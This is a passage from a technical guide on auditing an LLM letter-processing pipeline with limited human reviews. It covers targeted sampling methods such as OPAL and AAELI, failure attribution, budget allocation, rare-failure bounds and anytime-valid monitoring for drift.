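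In an artificial test with 7,000 data points and 1,400 labels, Li and colleagues used scores that exaggerated the differences between easy and hard cases. The scores implied a five-to-one ratio of errors, but the true ratio was two to one. The 1,400 targeted labels were worth 1,213 random ones combined with the same predictions, a loss of 13%. With the robust version, they were worth 1,491, a gain of 6.5%, so the benefit here was mainly in avoiding the loss.

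The method was also tested on text, with labels for political bias in news articles, politeness in online requests and misinformation in headlines. The language model GPT-4o made the predictions and stated its confidence in each. It was often overconfident, so ordinary targeting gave some texts a tiny chance of review and often produced wide intervals. The robust version was almost never worse than random sampling or ordinary targeting, and was sometimes much better than both.

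Robust sampling is guaranteed to be no worse than either end of the path only when the sample is large and the estimate of *ρ* is good. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen allowance can leave the probabilities too close to uniform or too far from it. The first batch of labels also counts against the review budget. With 400 reviews a month, a generous fixed floor is simpler and gives much of the same protection.

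### Learning how review probability should depend on uncertainty

OPAL (Optimized Policy for Allocation of Labels) learns the shape of the sampling rule, whereas robust sampling can move only along a fixed path between two rules. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, model the review probability as a smooth curve over the uncertainty score, built from a few joined polynomial pieces. The software chooses the curve that minimises the estimated variance while staying within the review budget and keeping every probability at or below one. This problem is convex, so standard software can find the best curve without getting stuck on a worse one.

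Because the curve is smooth, outputs with nearly the same uncertainty get nearly the same review probability, so one score that is slightly too low can't give an output an extreme weight. Ma and Candès found that their rule typically needed little or no additional uniform sampling, while sampling in proportion to uncertainty often needed a lot.

OPAL can also estimate quantities other than an average. In one experiment, Ma and Candès compared how common an enlarged heart is among patients under and over 40, using 19,596 chest X-ray records and a model's predictions. They measured the difference by the odds ratio, where the odds are the share of patients with the condition divided by the share without it. Only about a fifth of the patients were under 40, and an imprecise estimate for them makes the whole comparison imprecise. OPAL accounts for this when it divides the labels between the groups.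 Matching its precision with randomly chosen labels and no predictions would have taken nearly three times as many labels.

These gains are not comparable with those Li and colleagues report, because their baseline already includes the benefit of predictions. On the X-rays, OPAL still had higher precision than the more relevant alternatives, which were random labels with predictions and labels chosen in proportion to uncertainty.

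Ma and Candès ran a harder test on images of breast tumours, with 746 available for the audit. The classifier was right about 80% of the time but missed many cases of the rare subtype they wanted to count. Choosing images in proportion to the classifier's uncertainty did no better than labelling a random sample and ignoring the predictions, even when half the sampling probability was spread evenly across all the images. OPAL did better, particularly with larger budgets. Its advantage was much smaller on the protein data, where the two groups were similar in size and the predictions were reliable.

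OPAL's gain depends on the quality of the uncertainty scores it starts from. In a simulation with one large, easy group and one small, difficult group, about 2,000 labels chosen by OPAL were as informative as 3,500 random ones when the true uncertainties were known, and as 2,750 when a model had to estimate them. With estimated uncertainties, the simpler methods that used predictions gave wider intervals than labels alone.

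On the protein data, with fewer than about 500 labels, the intervals from OPAL and from proportional targeting sometimes contained the true value less often than the intended 90%. A monthly budget of 400 labels falls in that range. OPAL also adds little when the judge only flags or passes, because there are just two review probabilities to set and the Neyman formula already gives the best ones. It is a better option when the judge gives graded scores and the team can combine several months of labels, or when the team wants to compare two groups of letters.

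## Dividing reviews among steps, groups and rare failures

So far the team has used all 400 reviews to check the category step. It also has to check the steps before and after that one, and it may need separate figures for different groups of citizens or want to find the few letters that went badly wrong.

### Reviewing final results, single steps or failures

Suppose each of the three steps gets 95% of its outputs right and errors in different steps are independent. All three steps then succeed for 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 86% of letters. The other 14% end with a wrong result, although each step fails only 5% of the time.

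Experts can compare only the final result with the letter, or they can review each step's output given the input that step received. They can also start from final results and examine the steps only where the result is wrong. If any error in any step spoils the final result, 400 reviews give these margins:

| Design | Experts review | Final failure rate (14%) | Each step's failure rate (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
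| Final results only | 400 final results | ± 3.4 points | unknown |
| Steps, on different letters | 133 outputs of each step | unknown without further assumptions | ± 3.7 points |
| Steps, on the same letters | All three outputs of 133 letters | ± 5.9 points | ± 3.7 points |
| Tracing back | 280 final results, then all three outputs of the 40 that failed | ± 4.1 points | ± 2.6 points |

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out that final results show what users experience but make failures hard to diagnose. Reviews of single components show where to work but can miss errors in how the components fit together, so the paper recommends both. A team can do both by reviewing all three steps on the same letters, which probably saves time because the expert reads each letter only once. If the team reviews different letters for each step, it has to guess how the errors overlap. For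 example, if each step fails on 5% of letters, the total failure rate is 5% when the same letters fail at every step and 15% when no letter fails at more than one.

Tracing back is the most efficient design in the table because one review of a correct final result clears three steps. But it can miss errors that a later step corrects. For example, the extraction step may drop a concern that the summary step restores from the original letter. The final result is then correct, so nobody notices the mistake, which does no harm until someone changes the summary prompt.

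Experts also need a rule for judging a step that received a bad input. Suppose the extraction step loses the main concern in 5% of letters, and the category step makes its own mistakes in 5%. Experts who check the categories against the original letters will find 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75% wrong, while those who check them against the concerns that the category step received will find only 5% wrong. Rewriting the category prompt can fix only about half of the errors in the 9.75%, because the rest come from the extraction step.

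### Finding the step that caused a failure

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) uses the usual definition of the responsible step, which is the earliest step whose error causes the failure. *DeFA* (2026), an automated method, uses a language model to judge whether a failed run would have succeeded if a given step's output had been correct and later steps had continued from it. In one example, one step retrieves a table of film rankings, another compares two of the rankings, and a third outputs the resulting count. DeFA identifies the comparison as the responsible step, which matches the benchmark's annotation.

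A team with a fixed pipeline can run this test in practice. An expert corrects the list of concerns, the program reruns the category and summary steps, and the expert checks the new result. The model calls cost little, so the main expense is one correction and one more review. The test is inconclusive when two steps failed independently, because correcting either one alone doesn't fix the letter. If three steps each fail 5% of the time, this happens in about 5% of failed letters.

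Some pipelines include a step that checks earlier outputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to that step if it misses an error it was supposed to catch, because the system could still have recovered at that point.

Even with such rules, experts disagree about the cause of a failure. Chen and colleagues had experts annotate 220 failed runs of three agent systems, in which language models choose many of the actions. Before the experts discussed the runs, their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible component and 0.64 on the exact step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to a failure. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases, partly because they had different ideas of how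 the system should have approached the task. The paper therefore ranks steps by the share of experts who mark them, and recommends fixing the unanimous ones first. A pipeline with three fixed steps leaves less room for disagreement than these long runs.

Automated methods often name the right component but the wrong step. When given complete records and the correct answer to the task, the best method that Chen and colleagues tested without reruns found the right component in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. Rerunning the system from suspected steps raised the figure for steps to 33%. According to In and colleagues, much of this poor performance is due to benchmarks that accept only one answer. They find that models sampled several times identify many of the causes that experts name.

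People still have to settle some cases. For *ReCast* (2026), three newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, each labeled the root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs. All three chose the same step in 766 runs, and two of the three agreed in 346. The other 384, about a quarter, went to manual review. The models can all choose the wrong step, so a team should check some of the unanimous cases too.

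Finding the faulty step depends on the records as well as the method. When Chen and colleagues removed each step's inputs and the description of the system, accuracy at identifying the exact step fell from 30% to 17%. A team should therefore store every step's input with its output, which software can do automatically.

### Dividing the budget among steps

If the steps are not equally hard to measure, an equal split of the reviews wastes some of them. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide human labels among many tasks, where a task can be a survey question, a customer group or a type of audit. They measure a task's difficulty by the variance that remains after the tuned prediction-powered correction:

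*A* = Var(*Y* − *λ* × judge score),

with *λ* at its best value between 0 and 1. With *n* reviews, the estimate for that task has variance *A*/*n*. If task *q* has importance *w* and each of its reviews costs *c*, the total weighted variance is smallest when

*n* is proportional to √(*w* × *A*/*c*).

This is Neyman allocation applied to whole tasks.

The category step has a difficulty of 0.064, as calculated earlier. Suppose the extraction step has a difficulty of 0.04 and the summary step 0.16, the value for a step that fails 20% of the time and has a useless judge. With equal weights and costs, reviews are split in proportion to the square roots of the difficulties, which are 0.20, 0.253 and 0.40, so 400 reviews divide into about 94, 119 and 188. The total variance is (0.20 + 0.253 + 0.40)²/400 = 0.00182. An equal split gives 3 × (0.04 + 0.064 + 0.16)/400 = 0.00198, so the proportional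 split reduces the total variance by only 8%.

The best split changes if the team cares most about the step it measures least precisely. It then gives all three steps the same margin of error, which requires making each step's number of reviews proportional to *A* itself.

| Split | Extraction | Category | Summary | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 133 reviews, ± 3.4 points | 133 reviews, ± 4.3 points | 133 reviews, ± 6.8 points | 0.00198 |
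| Smallest total variance | 94 reviews, ± 4.0 points | 119 reviews, ± 4.5 points | 188 reviews, ± 5.7 points | 0.00182 |
| Same margin for every step | 61 reviews, ± 5.0 points | 97 reviews, ± 5.0 points | 242 reviews, ± 5.0 points | 0.00198 |

Giving every step the same margin has exactly the same total variance as the equal split, but the widest margin falls from 6.8 to 5.0 points. A department that switches off any step with a failure rate above some limit would probably prefer this split. If a wrong category does far more harm than a poor summary, the team can instead give the category step a higher weight. With a weight of four, the split that minimizes the weighted variance becomes 72, 183 and 145 reviews.

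### Learning the difficulties during the audit

A team with no earlier labels doesn't know these difficulties, so Ye and colleagues estimate them during the audit. As in Neyman allocation, the next review should go where it reduces the variance most for its cost, which is the task with the largest index *w* × *A*/(*c* × *n*²). If two tasks have difficulties of 4 and 1 and ten labels each, and *w* and *c* are both 1, the index is 0.04 for the harder task and 0.01 for the easier one.

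Using the estimated difficulties directly has the same weakness as a small pilot. If a step's first few labels happen to be clean, its estimated difficulty is zero and it gets no more reviews. The upper-confidence-bound rule avoids this by replacing *A* with a high but plausible value, (√*Â* + *r*)², where *Â* is the current estimate and *r* is an allowance for uncertainty that shrinks as labels accumulate.

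The audit starts with a few reviews of each task. The software then calculates the index for every task, sends an expert an output from the task with the highest index, and uses the expert's label to update that task's *λ* and difficulty. It repeats these steps until the budget runs out. A team that works in batches can update the index after each batch.

Ye and colleagues prove that the expected total variance exceeds the best possible total by an amount that shrinks in proportion to ln(*B*)/*B*², where *B* is the budget. The total shrinks only as 1/*B*, so the excess approaches zero relative to the total as the budget grows. The proof assumes that labels and judge scores are bounded, that the judge's scores vary, and that no task is perfectly predictable.

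With the constants used in the proof, the starting phase would also require more than 35,000 reviews per step for a judge that flags 14% of outputs. The simulations started with three reviews per task, so they are better evidence than the theorem for a monthly budget of 400 reviews.

In one of them, Ye and colleagues used 68 survey questions with real human answers and predictions by GPT-4o of how each person would reply. The predictions were useless for 38% of the questions. With 1,000 labels, about 15 per question, the methods compared as follows:

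| Method | Total variance above the best possible |
|---|---|
| Upper-confidence-bound rule | 3.9% |
| Equal split | 10.6% |
| Pilot with 30% of the budget left after the initial labels | 19.7% |
| Current estimates without an allowance | 127.6% |

These percentages are roughly the extra budget each method would need to match the best split. The pilot did worse than the equal split because about six labels per question were too few to estimate the difficulties. When Ye and colleagues made all difficulties equal, the adaptive rule's variance was 1.9% higher than the equal split's. When they made the difficulties much more uneven than in the original data, the adaptive rule's variance was 11.7% above the best possible, and the equal split's was 40.3% above it.

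The comparison uses the true difficulties and the number of labels per task, so it measures how well the labels are divided among tasks, not the error of the estimates. It leaves out the bias that can arise when early results determine how many more reviews a task gets, as with pooled pilot labels.

Ye and colleagues recommend the method when there are about ten or more tasks with at least ten labels each. A three-step pipeline has too few tasks, and in the example even the perfect split reduces the variance by only 8%. The team can use last month's difficulties in the square-root formula or split the reviews equally.

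### Separate figures for many groups

Estimating a separate failure rate for each user group takes far more reviews. Suppose the department wants the category step's failure rate in each of 20 districts, with 500 letters per district and a margin of ± 5 points. At a failure rate near 10%, this takes 139 reviews per district, or about 109 after correcting for the small number of letters in each district. All 20 districts together need about 2,180 reviews, which would use more than five months of the review budget.

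Even then, on average one of the 20 intervals will miss its district's true rate. To be 95% confident that all 20 contain the true rates, the team can use a 99.75% interval for each. This raises the factor from 1.96 to 3.02, so the audit needs about 199 reviews per district, or ten months of reviews in total.

Spreading 400 reviews over the 20 districts gives each one 20 reviews and a margin of about ±13 points. Even if every district has the same true rate of 10%, there is a 59% chance that at least one shows a rate of 25% or more, so ranking the districts by these rates would mostly reflect luck.

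A budget of 400 reviews is enough to measure one small group separately. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 letters are in Welsh. A random sample of 400 would contain only about eight of them, but reviewing 82 Welsh letters would measure their failure rate to within ± 5 points. The remaining 318 reviews would still give a margin of ± 3.3 points for all other letters. The team should decide in advance which few groups need their own figure.

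### Finding rare failures and bounding them

Suppose the pipeline files some letters about immediate danger to someone as routine, and these make up one in 1,000 of all letters, or ten a month. Experts who review 400 random letters have a 67% chance (0.999⁴⁰⁰) of seeing none of them, and find 0.4 on average.

A risk score can make rare failures much easier to find. If eight of the ten failures are among the 200 outputs with the highest scores, experts who review those 200 find all eight. The department can then correct these letters before they harm anyone, which is usually the most urgent task.

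Finding eight failures gives the team little information about how many remain. Suppose the experts use their other 200 reviews on a random sample of the remaining 9,800 letters. The team has already found 80% of the failures and only two are left, so the sample has a 96% chance of containing neither. If all 200 reviews are clean, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/200 = 1.5% on the remaining failure rate, so the team can't rule out another 147 failures.

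Using the remaining reviews on the next 800 letters in the ranking doesn't solve this. If reviews of 200 random letters from those 800 find no failures, at most about 12 failures remain in that group, but nobody has checked the other 9,000 letters. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than ten failures remain among all 9,800 letters, the experts would need to review about 2,540 random letters and find no failures.

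A team should report the failures it found separately from the upper limit on the number it may have missed. A better risk score increases the number found, but the limit depends on how many of the letters not selected by the score the experts review at random. If the department accepts a high limit, it can use most of its reviews to look for failures. If a single missed letter would be unacceptable, 400 reviews a month can't provide enough assurance, and the department needs a different safeguard, such as having a person read every incoming letter for signs of danger.

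### Measuring policy violations at Pinterest

Pinterest has a similar problem on a much larger scale. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform's staff estimate the share of views that go to content violating a given policy. The system has run daily for more than a year.

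It draws a new sample every day, with each item's sampling weight equal to

views × (risk score + a small constant).

The constant sets a minimum level of review. The risk score affects only which items enter the sample, and items without a score receive a typical one. A language model labels the sampled items using instructions that policy specialists have reviewed, and people check a random subset of its labels.

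If *C* is an item's number of views, *Y* its label (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise) and *p* its selection probability in each draw, the estimated share is

sum of (*C* × *Y*/*p*) / sum of (*C*/*p*),

with both sums over the sampled items. Since *p* is proportional to views times score, apart from the small constant, the views cancel and each label has a weight of about 1/score. An item with a score of 0.5 therefore counts twice, and one with a score of 0.01 counts 100 times.

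The same sample provides estimates for each country, part of the site or age of content, because the system stores how many of an item's views came from each segment. The estimate for a small segment still has a wide interval if few sampled items had views there.

For one policy, the sample contained 6.0 times as many violations as one drawn by views alone, and with 50,000 labels a day the system can detect a 6.0% change relative to the policy's usual rate. For a second policy, the sample contained 11.4 times as many violations, and the system can detect a 6.5% relative change with 100,000 labels a day. For a third, it contained 10.8 times as many, and the system can detect a 5.0% relative change with 10,000 labels a day. Dobi and colleagues keep the actual rates confidential.

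More violations in the sample don't always make the estimate more precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, Dobi and colleagues raised the risk score to different powers before calculating the weights.

| Power of the risk score | Violations in the sample | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (score ignored) | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.54 |
| 4 | 20% | about 1.6 |

Raising the score to the power of 4 yields about 40 times as many violations in the sample as ignoring the score does, but the interval is wider. Each item's weight is then about 1/score⁴, so an item with a score of 0.1 counts 625 times as much as one with 0.5, and a few low-scoring items dominate the result. The 10,000 labels are about as informative as 100 equally weighted ones. Dobi and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest power that finds enough violations.

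A risk score can also become less accurate over time. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a moderate and a severe loss of accuracy, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true rate on average, but the intervals widened by 27% and 63% respectively. The samples also contained fewer violations, so Pinterest monitors that count as well as the interval.

At such low rates, the labeller's false alarms distort the measured rate more than missed violations do, just as reviewers' wrong rejections distort a low failure rate. If 0.1% of views go to violations and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, the measured rate is 0.19% when it recognises 90% of violations and 0.15% when it recognises only 50%. Pinterest therefore designs its prompts mainly to avoid false alarms, and specialists recheck the most heavily weighted violations when the estimate moves enough to trigger an alert. For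 the ten dangerous letters a month, having a second expert check every reported failure also guards against false alarms.

The letter team can use the same design, but its budget is much smaller. If a risk score increased the number of severe failures in the sample tenfold, the team would find about four a month in 400 reviews instead of 0.4. The chance of finding nine or more in a month would then be about 2%. But if the number of severe failures doubled, that chance would still be only 41%.

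## Monitoring a live stream

So far the team has calculated its failure rate once, after the last review of the month. In practice it will check the rate every week, so that a rise starting on the 3rd doesn't go unnoticed until the 31st. But an ordinary 95% interval is only reliable for a single check at a time fixed in advance.

### What repeated looks do to an interval

Suppose the failure rate stays at 10% all month. The experts review 100 randomly chosen outputs a week, and every Friday the team calculates a 95% interval from all the reviews so far. Each interval has a 5% chance of excluding the true rate, but the chance that at least one of the four does is 12.6%. (It would be 18.5% if each interval used separate reviews.) Over a year of weekly checks, the chance of at least one such miss rises to about 32%. A team that raises an alarm whenever its interval excludes 10% will therefore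 raise many false alarms.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated streams of right-or-wrong results and used a limit that should fail 10% of the time. When they checked the limit once, it failed about that often. When they kept checking it as results arrived, the share of streams with a false alarm soon rose well above 10%.

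If the team plans exactly four looks, it can allow each one a quarter of the 5% error. The factor 1.96 becomes 2.50, and the margin after 400 reviews grows from ± 2.9 to ± 3.7 points. An equal split doesn't work for monitoring without an end date. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried halving the allowance at every look, but the intervals stopped shrinking as data accumulated. Reducing the allowance more slowly helped, but the limits were still looser than those from the betting method described next.

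### A bet against the failure rate

A confidence sequence stays valid however often the team looks. One way to build it starts with a gambler who doubts that the failure rate is 10% and bets on each label before the expert gives it. At a failure rate of 10%, fair odds are 9 to 1, so a £1 bet that the output is wrong wins £9 or loses the £1. The gambler starts with £1 and always stakes a ninth of the current wealth. Each wrong output then doubles the wealth, and each right one reduces it by a ninth. If the failure rate really is 10%, the average result of a bet is

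0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 8/9 = 0.2 + 0.8 = 1,

and the gambler can't expect to gain anything. If the rate is 20%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.20 × ln 2 + 0.80 × ln(8/9) = 0.044 per review on average, and the wealth reaches £20 after roughly 70 reviews.

Ville's inequality limits how often luck alone can produce such a gain. In a fair game that starts with £1 and allows no debt, the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. If the gambler reached £20 in more than 5% of games and always stopped there, the average final wealth would be more than 0.05 × £20 = £1, which is impossible in a fair game. The limit covers the whole game, so the team can check the wealth after every review and reject a failure rate of 10% if the wealth ever reaches £20.

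To get an interval, the team plays a separate game against every candidate rate *m*, for instance 0.1%, 0.2% and so on. With *Y* = 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, each review multiplies the wealth by

1 + *λ*(*Y* − *m*).

The gambler chooses *λ* before seeing the label, and a negative *λ* bets on a rate below *m*. The interval contains all the rates whose gamblers have never reached £20. The gambler who bets against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20, so there is at least a 95% chance that the true rate is never excluded.

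The size of the bets affects only how fast the interval shrinks. A simple choice is to divide the first pound evenly among gamblers who each believe in a different rate between 0 and 100%. After *k* errors in *n* reviews, their combined wealth in the game against *m* is

1/[(*n* + 1) × probability of exactly *k* errors if the rate is *m*].

With 40 errors in 400 reviews, an error rate is excluded if the chance of getting exactly 40 errors at that rate is less than 1 in 8,020 (401 × 20).

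### What the guarantee costs

The table shows the two kinds of interval when the experts find errors in 10% of the reviewed outputs.

| Reviews | Wilson interval, one planned look | Confidence sequence, any number of looks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.5% to 17.4% | 2.9% to 22.8% |
| 200 | 6.6% to 14.9% | 4.3% to 18.8% |
| 400 | 7.4% to 13.3% | 5.5% to 16.1% |
| 1,600 | 8.6% to 11.6% | 7.4% to 13.0% |

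After 400 reviews, the confidence sequence is 1.8 times as wide as the ordinary interval, and it needs more than three times as many reviews to become equally narrow. Better bets only slightly reduce the number of extra reviews. If the team plans only a few looks, dividing the 5% error probability among them requires fewer reviews. The confidence sequence is worth the extra reviews when the team doesn't know how often it will look, or wants to stop as soon as the result is precise enough.

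### AAELI: choosing reviews as outputs arrive

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines a confidence sequence with targeted reviews. In its method, AAELI, one or more cheap judges score each output as it arrives. The software turns the scores into a review probability and sends the output to an expert with that probability. The probability may also depend on all earlier labels.

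At first there are no labels to learn from, so every output has the same review probability until the experts have labeled at least 30 outputs. At the 4% review rate in the running example, this would take about 750 letters, or a little over two days.

The software then fits a model that predicts from the judges' scores how likely an output is to be wrong. Gao and colleagues use a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The fit uses inverse-probability weights. From the predictions the software estimates the standard deviation *σ* of the expert's label for outputs with similar scores, and sets

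review probability = *σ*/*τ*,

with a floor below and a maximum of 1. It chooses *τ* so that the average probability over past outputs matches the review budget, which requires no labels. In the experiments it refits the model every 50 outputs. With a judge that only flags or passes, the rule would gradually approach the Neyman split. It would start far from there, because 30 random labels contain only about three errors.

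AAELI then calculates two kinds of quantity from each output. As before, *R* is 1 for a reviewed output and 0 otherwise, and *π* is the review probability. The predicted chance of an error is *f*. For each candidate rate *m*, the first quantity is

*A* = (*R*/*π*) × (*Y* − *m*).

Its average is zero only if *m* is the true rate. The second kind doesn't use the label:

*B*₁ = *R*/*π* − 1 and *B*₂ = (*R*/*π* − 1) × *f*.

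*B*₁ and *B*₂ both average zero whatever the failure rate is. If the experts happen to receive too many suspicious outputs, *B*₂ is positive and *A* is probably also too high. Subtracting suitable multiples of *B*₁ and *B*₂ from *A* therefore removes some of the noise. With multiples of −*m* and 1, the result is the formula of Zrnic and Candès minus the candidate rate. AAELI instead learns the multiples from past outputs, so it can correct for a judge whose scores are consistently too high or too low.

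The gamblers bet on this combined score, and the software excludes every rate whose game reaches £20. Auditing stops when the remaining interval is as narrow as the team asked for. The guarantee depends on the random draws and their recorded probabilities, so it holds even if the judges are useless. Labels with a low review probability count heavily, so the gamblers must bet little to be sure of never going into debt. A higher review floor lets them bet more.

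The name refers to empirical likelihood, an older method that reweights the observed data until equations like these hold exactly. Gao and colleagues prove that betting on one learned combination keeps the main information in all three equations and costs less than spreading bets over every possible combination.

### Tests on three datasets

Gao and colleagues tested AAELI on data that people had already labelled, with an average review rate of 20% and three cheap judges. On Chatbot Arena, they measured how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the same answer as people in 10,000 comparisons. On AllSides, they measured the average political leaning of 8,296 news articles, with left, centre and right coded as 0, 0.5 and 1. On Misinfo, they measured the share of news headlines that contain misinformation. The table gives the number of labels needed for an interval 0.10 wide, or about ±5 points.

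| Data | True value | AAELI | Strongest rival | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.62 | about 870 | about 1,100 | 21% |
| AllSides | 0.52 | 483 | 566 | 15% |
| Misinfo | 0.55 | 616 | 742 | 17% |

All three comparisons are with the robust sampling method of Li, Zrnic and Candès, which Gao and colleagues extended with betting so that it also allows repeated looks. AAELI's advantage was usually larger for narrower intervals. On AllSides it saved 23% at a width of 0.06. The intervals contained the true value throughout the stream in more than 95% of runs.

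These savings apply only to teams that need repeated looks. A team that looks once can get ±5 points on Chatbot Arena from a simple random sample of about 362 labels, with no judge (3.84 × 0.62 × 0.38/0.05²). In Gao and colleagues' artificial data, AAELI's confidence sequence was 0.054 wide after 10,000 outputs, while its interval for a single look was 0.034 wide. If the same ratio held in the running example, the Neyman margin of ±2.2 points would grow to about ±3.5 with repeated looks.

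On the artificial data, the learned review rule needed 10% fewer labels than random reviewing at a width of 0.06. The way AAELI combines labels and predictions made a bigger difference. With random reviewing at a width of 0.07, it needed 36% fewer labels than betting on the ordinary prediction-powered estimate. Reviewing the outputs on which the judges disagreed most was clearly worse than reviewing at random. A small team could therefore keep random reviews and still get much of the benefit. None of the tests had a failure rate near 10% or a review rate as low as 4%, so the savings in the letter pipeline could be quite different.

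### When the failure rate itself changes

Gao and colleagues assume that all outputs come from the same unchanging population and that experts make no mistakes. Whenever a live pipeline's letters, model or prompts change, the first assumption fails and the estimate mixes old and new failure rates.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence that allows the failure rate to change from one output to the next. It covers the running rate, which is the average of all the rates since monitoring began. This makes the interval valid again, but after a long history the running rate responds slowly to a recent rise. Suppose the team has 2,400 reviews from six months at a failure rate of 10%, and the rate then jumps to 15%. The running rate reaches 12% only after another 1,600 reviews, which take four months to collect.

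A monitor that looks only at recent outputs does better, but it still needs time to collect evidence. If the team knows that the old rate was 10% and plans one test at the 5% level, the number of reviews needed to detect a rise to 15% with 80% probability is

[1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 × √(0.15 × 0.85)]²/0.05² = (0.588 + 0.300)²/0.0025 = 315.

At 100 reviews a week, this takes just over three weeks. The pipeline handles about 2,500 letters a week, so the rise adds about 390 errors in that time.

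| Rise from 10% to | Reviews needed | Weeks | Additional wrong letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1,853 | 18.5 | about 930 |
| 15% | 315 | 3.2 | about 390 |
| 20% | 85 | 0.9 | about 210 |

A small rise does more damage than a large one before the team can detect it, because the number of reviews needed grows so quickly as the rise gets smaller. If the team has to estimate the old rate, detecting a rise to 15% takes about 685 reviews from before the change and 685 from after it.

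### Sliding windows and restarts

The simplest monitor is a sliding window of the latest reviews. Suppose the team raises an alarm when the experts find at least 16 errors in the latest 100 reviews. If the error rate jumps to 20%, there is an 87% chance of an alarm after one week. With a window of 400 reviews and an alarm at 52 errors, the chance is only about 41%, because three quarters of the reviews are from before the change. But the shorter window gives a much less precise estimate of the error rate, with a margin of about ±6 points.

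Using a window doesn't prevent false alarms from repeated checks. Even at a constant failure rate of 10%, the 100-review window raises a false alarm in 4% of weeks, or about twice a year. Checking more often makes this worse. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) applied a 5% test to a rolling window after every new observation, which Li describes as common practice in industry. The test raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

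When the team changes a prompt, it knows the date, so it should start a new confidence sequence for the new version. The old labels remain useful as a record of the old version. The new interval is still wide after 100 reviews, from about 3% to 23%. A team that edits its prompt every two weeks never gets more than 200 reviews of any version, so it's better to collect several edits and release them together. Each restart also adds a 5% chance of error. With 12 restarts a year, the chance that at least one sequence misses its true rate could be as high as 46%. The team can reduce that chance by using a higher confidence level for each sequence.

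*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes a test of whether an update has improved accuracy, worsened it, or left it the same within a chosen tolerance. The test limits the chance of a wrong conclusion no matter when it stops, and uses a judge to improve the estimate and to choose what people label.

### Detecting a change with no known date

A provider may update its model unannounced, so the team often doesn't know when to restart. Sequential change detection solves this by testing every possible starting date at once. In betting terms, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds a new gambler with £1 at every review and raises an alarm when the gamblers' total wealth reaches a threshold *A*. While the failure rate is still 10%, the gamblers can't expect to gain, and after *n* reviews they have brought in only £*n*. A false alarm therefore takes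 at least *A* reviews on average. CUSUM, a close relative, keeps a single gambler and restores the wealth to £1 whenever it falls below that.

For at most one false alarm a year on average, the team sets *A* to 5,200 reviews. Gamblers who expect a rise to 15% multiply their wealth by 1.5 for a wrong output and by 0.944 for a right one. If the rise happens, the logarithm of their wealth grows by

0.15 × ln 1.5 + 0.85 × ln 0.944 = 0.0122

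per review, so the alarm comes after roughly ln(5,200)/0.0122 = 700 reviews, or seven weeks. This is more than twice as long as the single planned test needs, because the detector has to guard against a false alarm at every review of the year. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) similarly finds that its detection delay shrinks as the rise in a model's expected error grows.

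The average time between false alarms can be misleading. If a detector raises a false alarm within the first week in 90% of cases and after ten years in the rest, the average is about a year. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) uses a similar counterexample to show that a bound on this average isn't enough. The team should instead limit the chance of a false alarm within a fixed period, such as a year.

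Reviews can also come in bursts. Cao studies monitors that label few outputs in normal times but can label every output when there are signs of a problem. If only a share *b* of outputs gets a label, waiting for the next label can add about 1/*b* outputs to the delay. With *b* = 4%, this is 25 letters, or less than two hours. Collecting the evidence takes far longer, but if the experts could review every letter during an emergency, they would finish 700 reviews in about two days. That would use almost two months of the normal review budget, so the team needs a good reason to start.

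A change in the letters can be such a reason, but it doesn't prove that the pipeline has become worse. Cao tested an income-prediction model on census data from two places that differed from California by similar amounts. The model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, DC, but rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Cao therefore uses unusual inputs only to request labels and bases the alarm on the labels alone. The drawback is that even a harmless change can lead the monitor to request nearly every label.

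Podkopaev and Ramdas also raise an alarm only for harmful changes. Their test does so when the lower confidence limit on the current failure rate exceeds the upper limit on the old rate plus a tolerance. If the old rate comes from 400 reviews with 40 errors, its upper limit is 13.4%, and a tolerance of two points puts the alarm threshold at 15.4%. A rise to 15% would then never count as harmful, however many new reviews the team collected. The team can avoid this by using a larger baseline sample or a fixed threshold, which the method also allows.

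### How much a judge speeds up the alarm

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a judge to the running-rate monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas. At each step, the extended monitor combines a few human labels with judge scores for many other outputs. It sets the judge's weight using only past data so that the guarantee still holds.

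In one test, a small language model answered questions, and each step provided one human label and 15 unlabelled answers. Zhang and colleagues introduced harder questions at step 200, and the running error rate exceeded the allowed level at step 280. On average, the monitor raised an alarm at around step 500 with the judge and 530 without it. A stronger judge, GPT-4.1, brought the average down to 450. That was still about 170 labels after the error rate exceeded the allowed level, even though the experiment's default settings allow a 25% chance of a false alarm.

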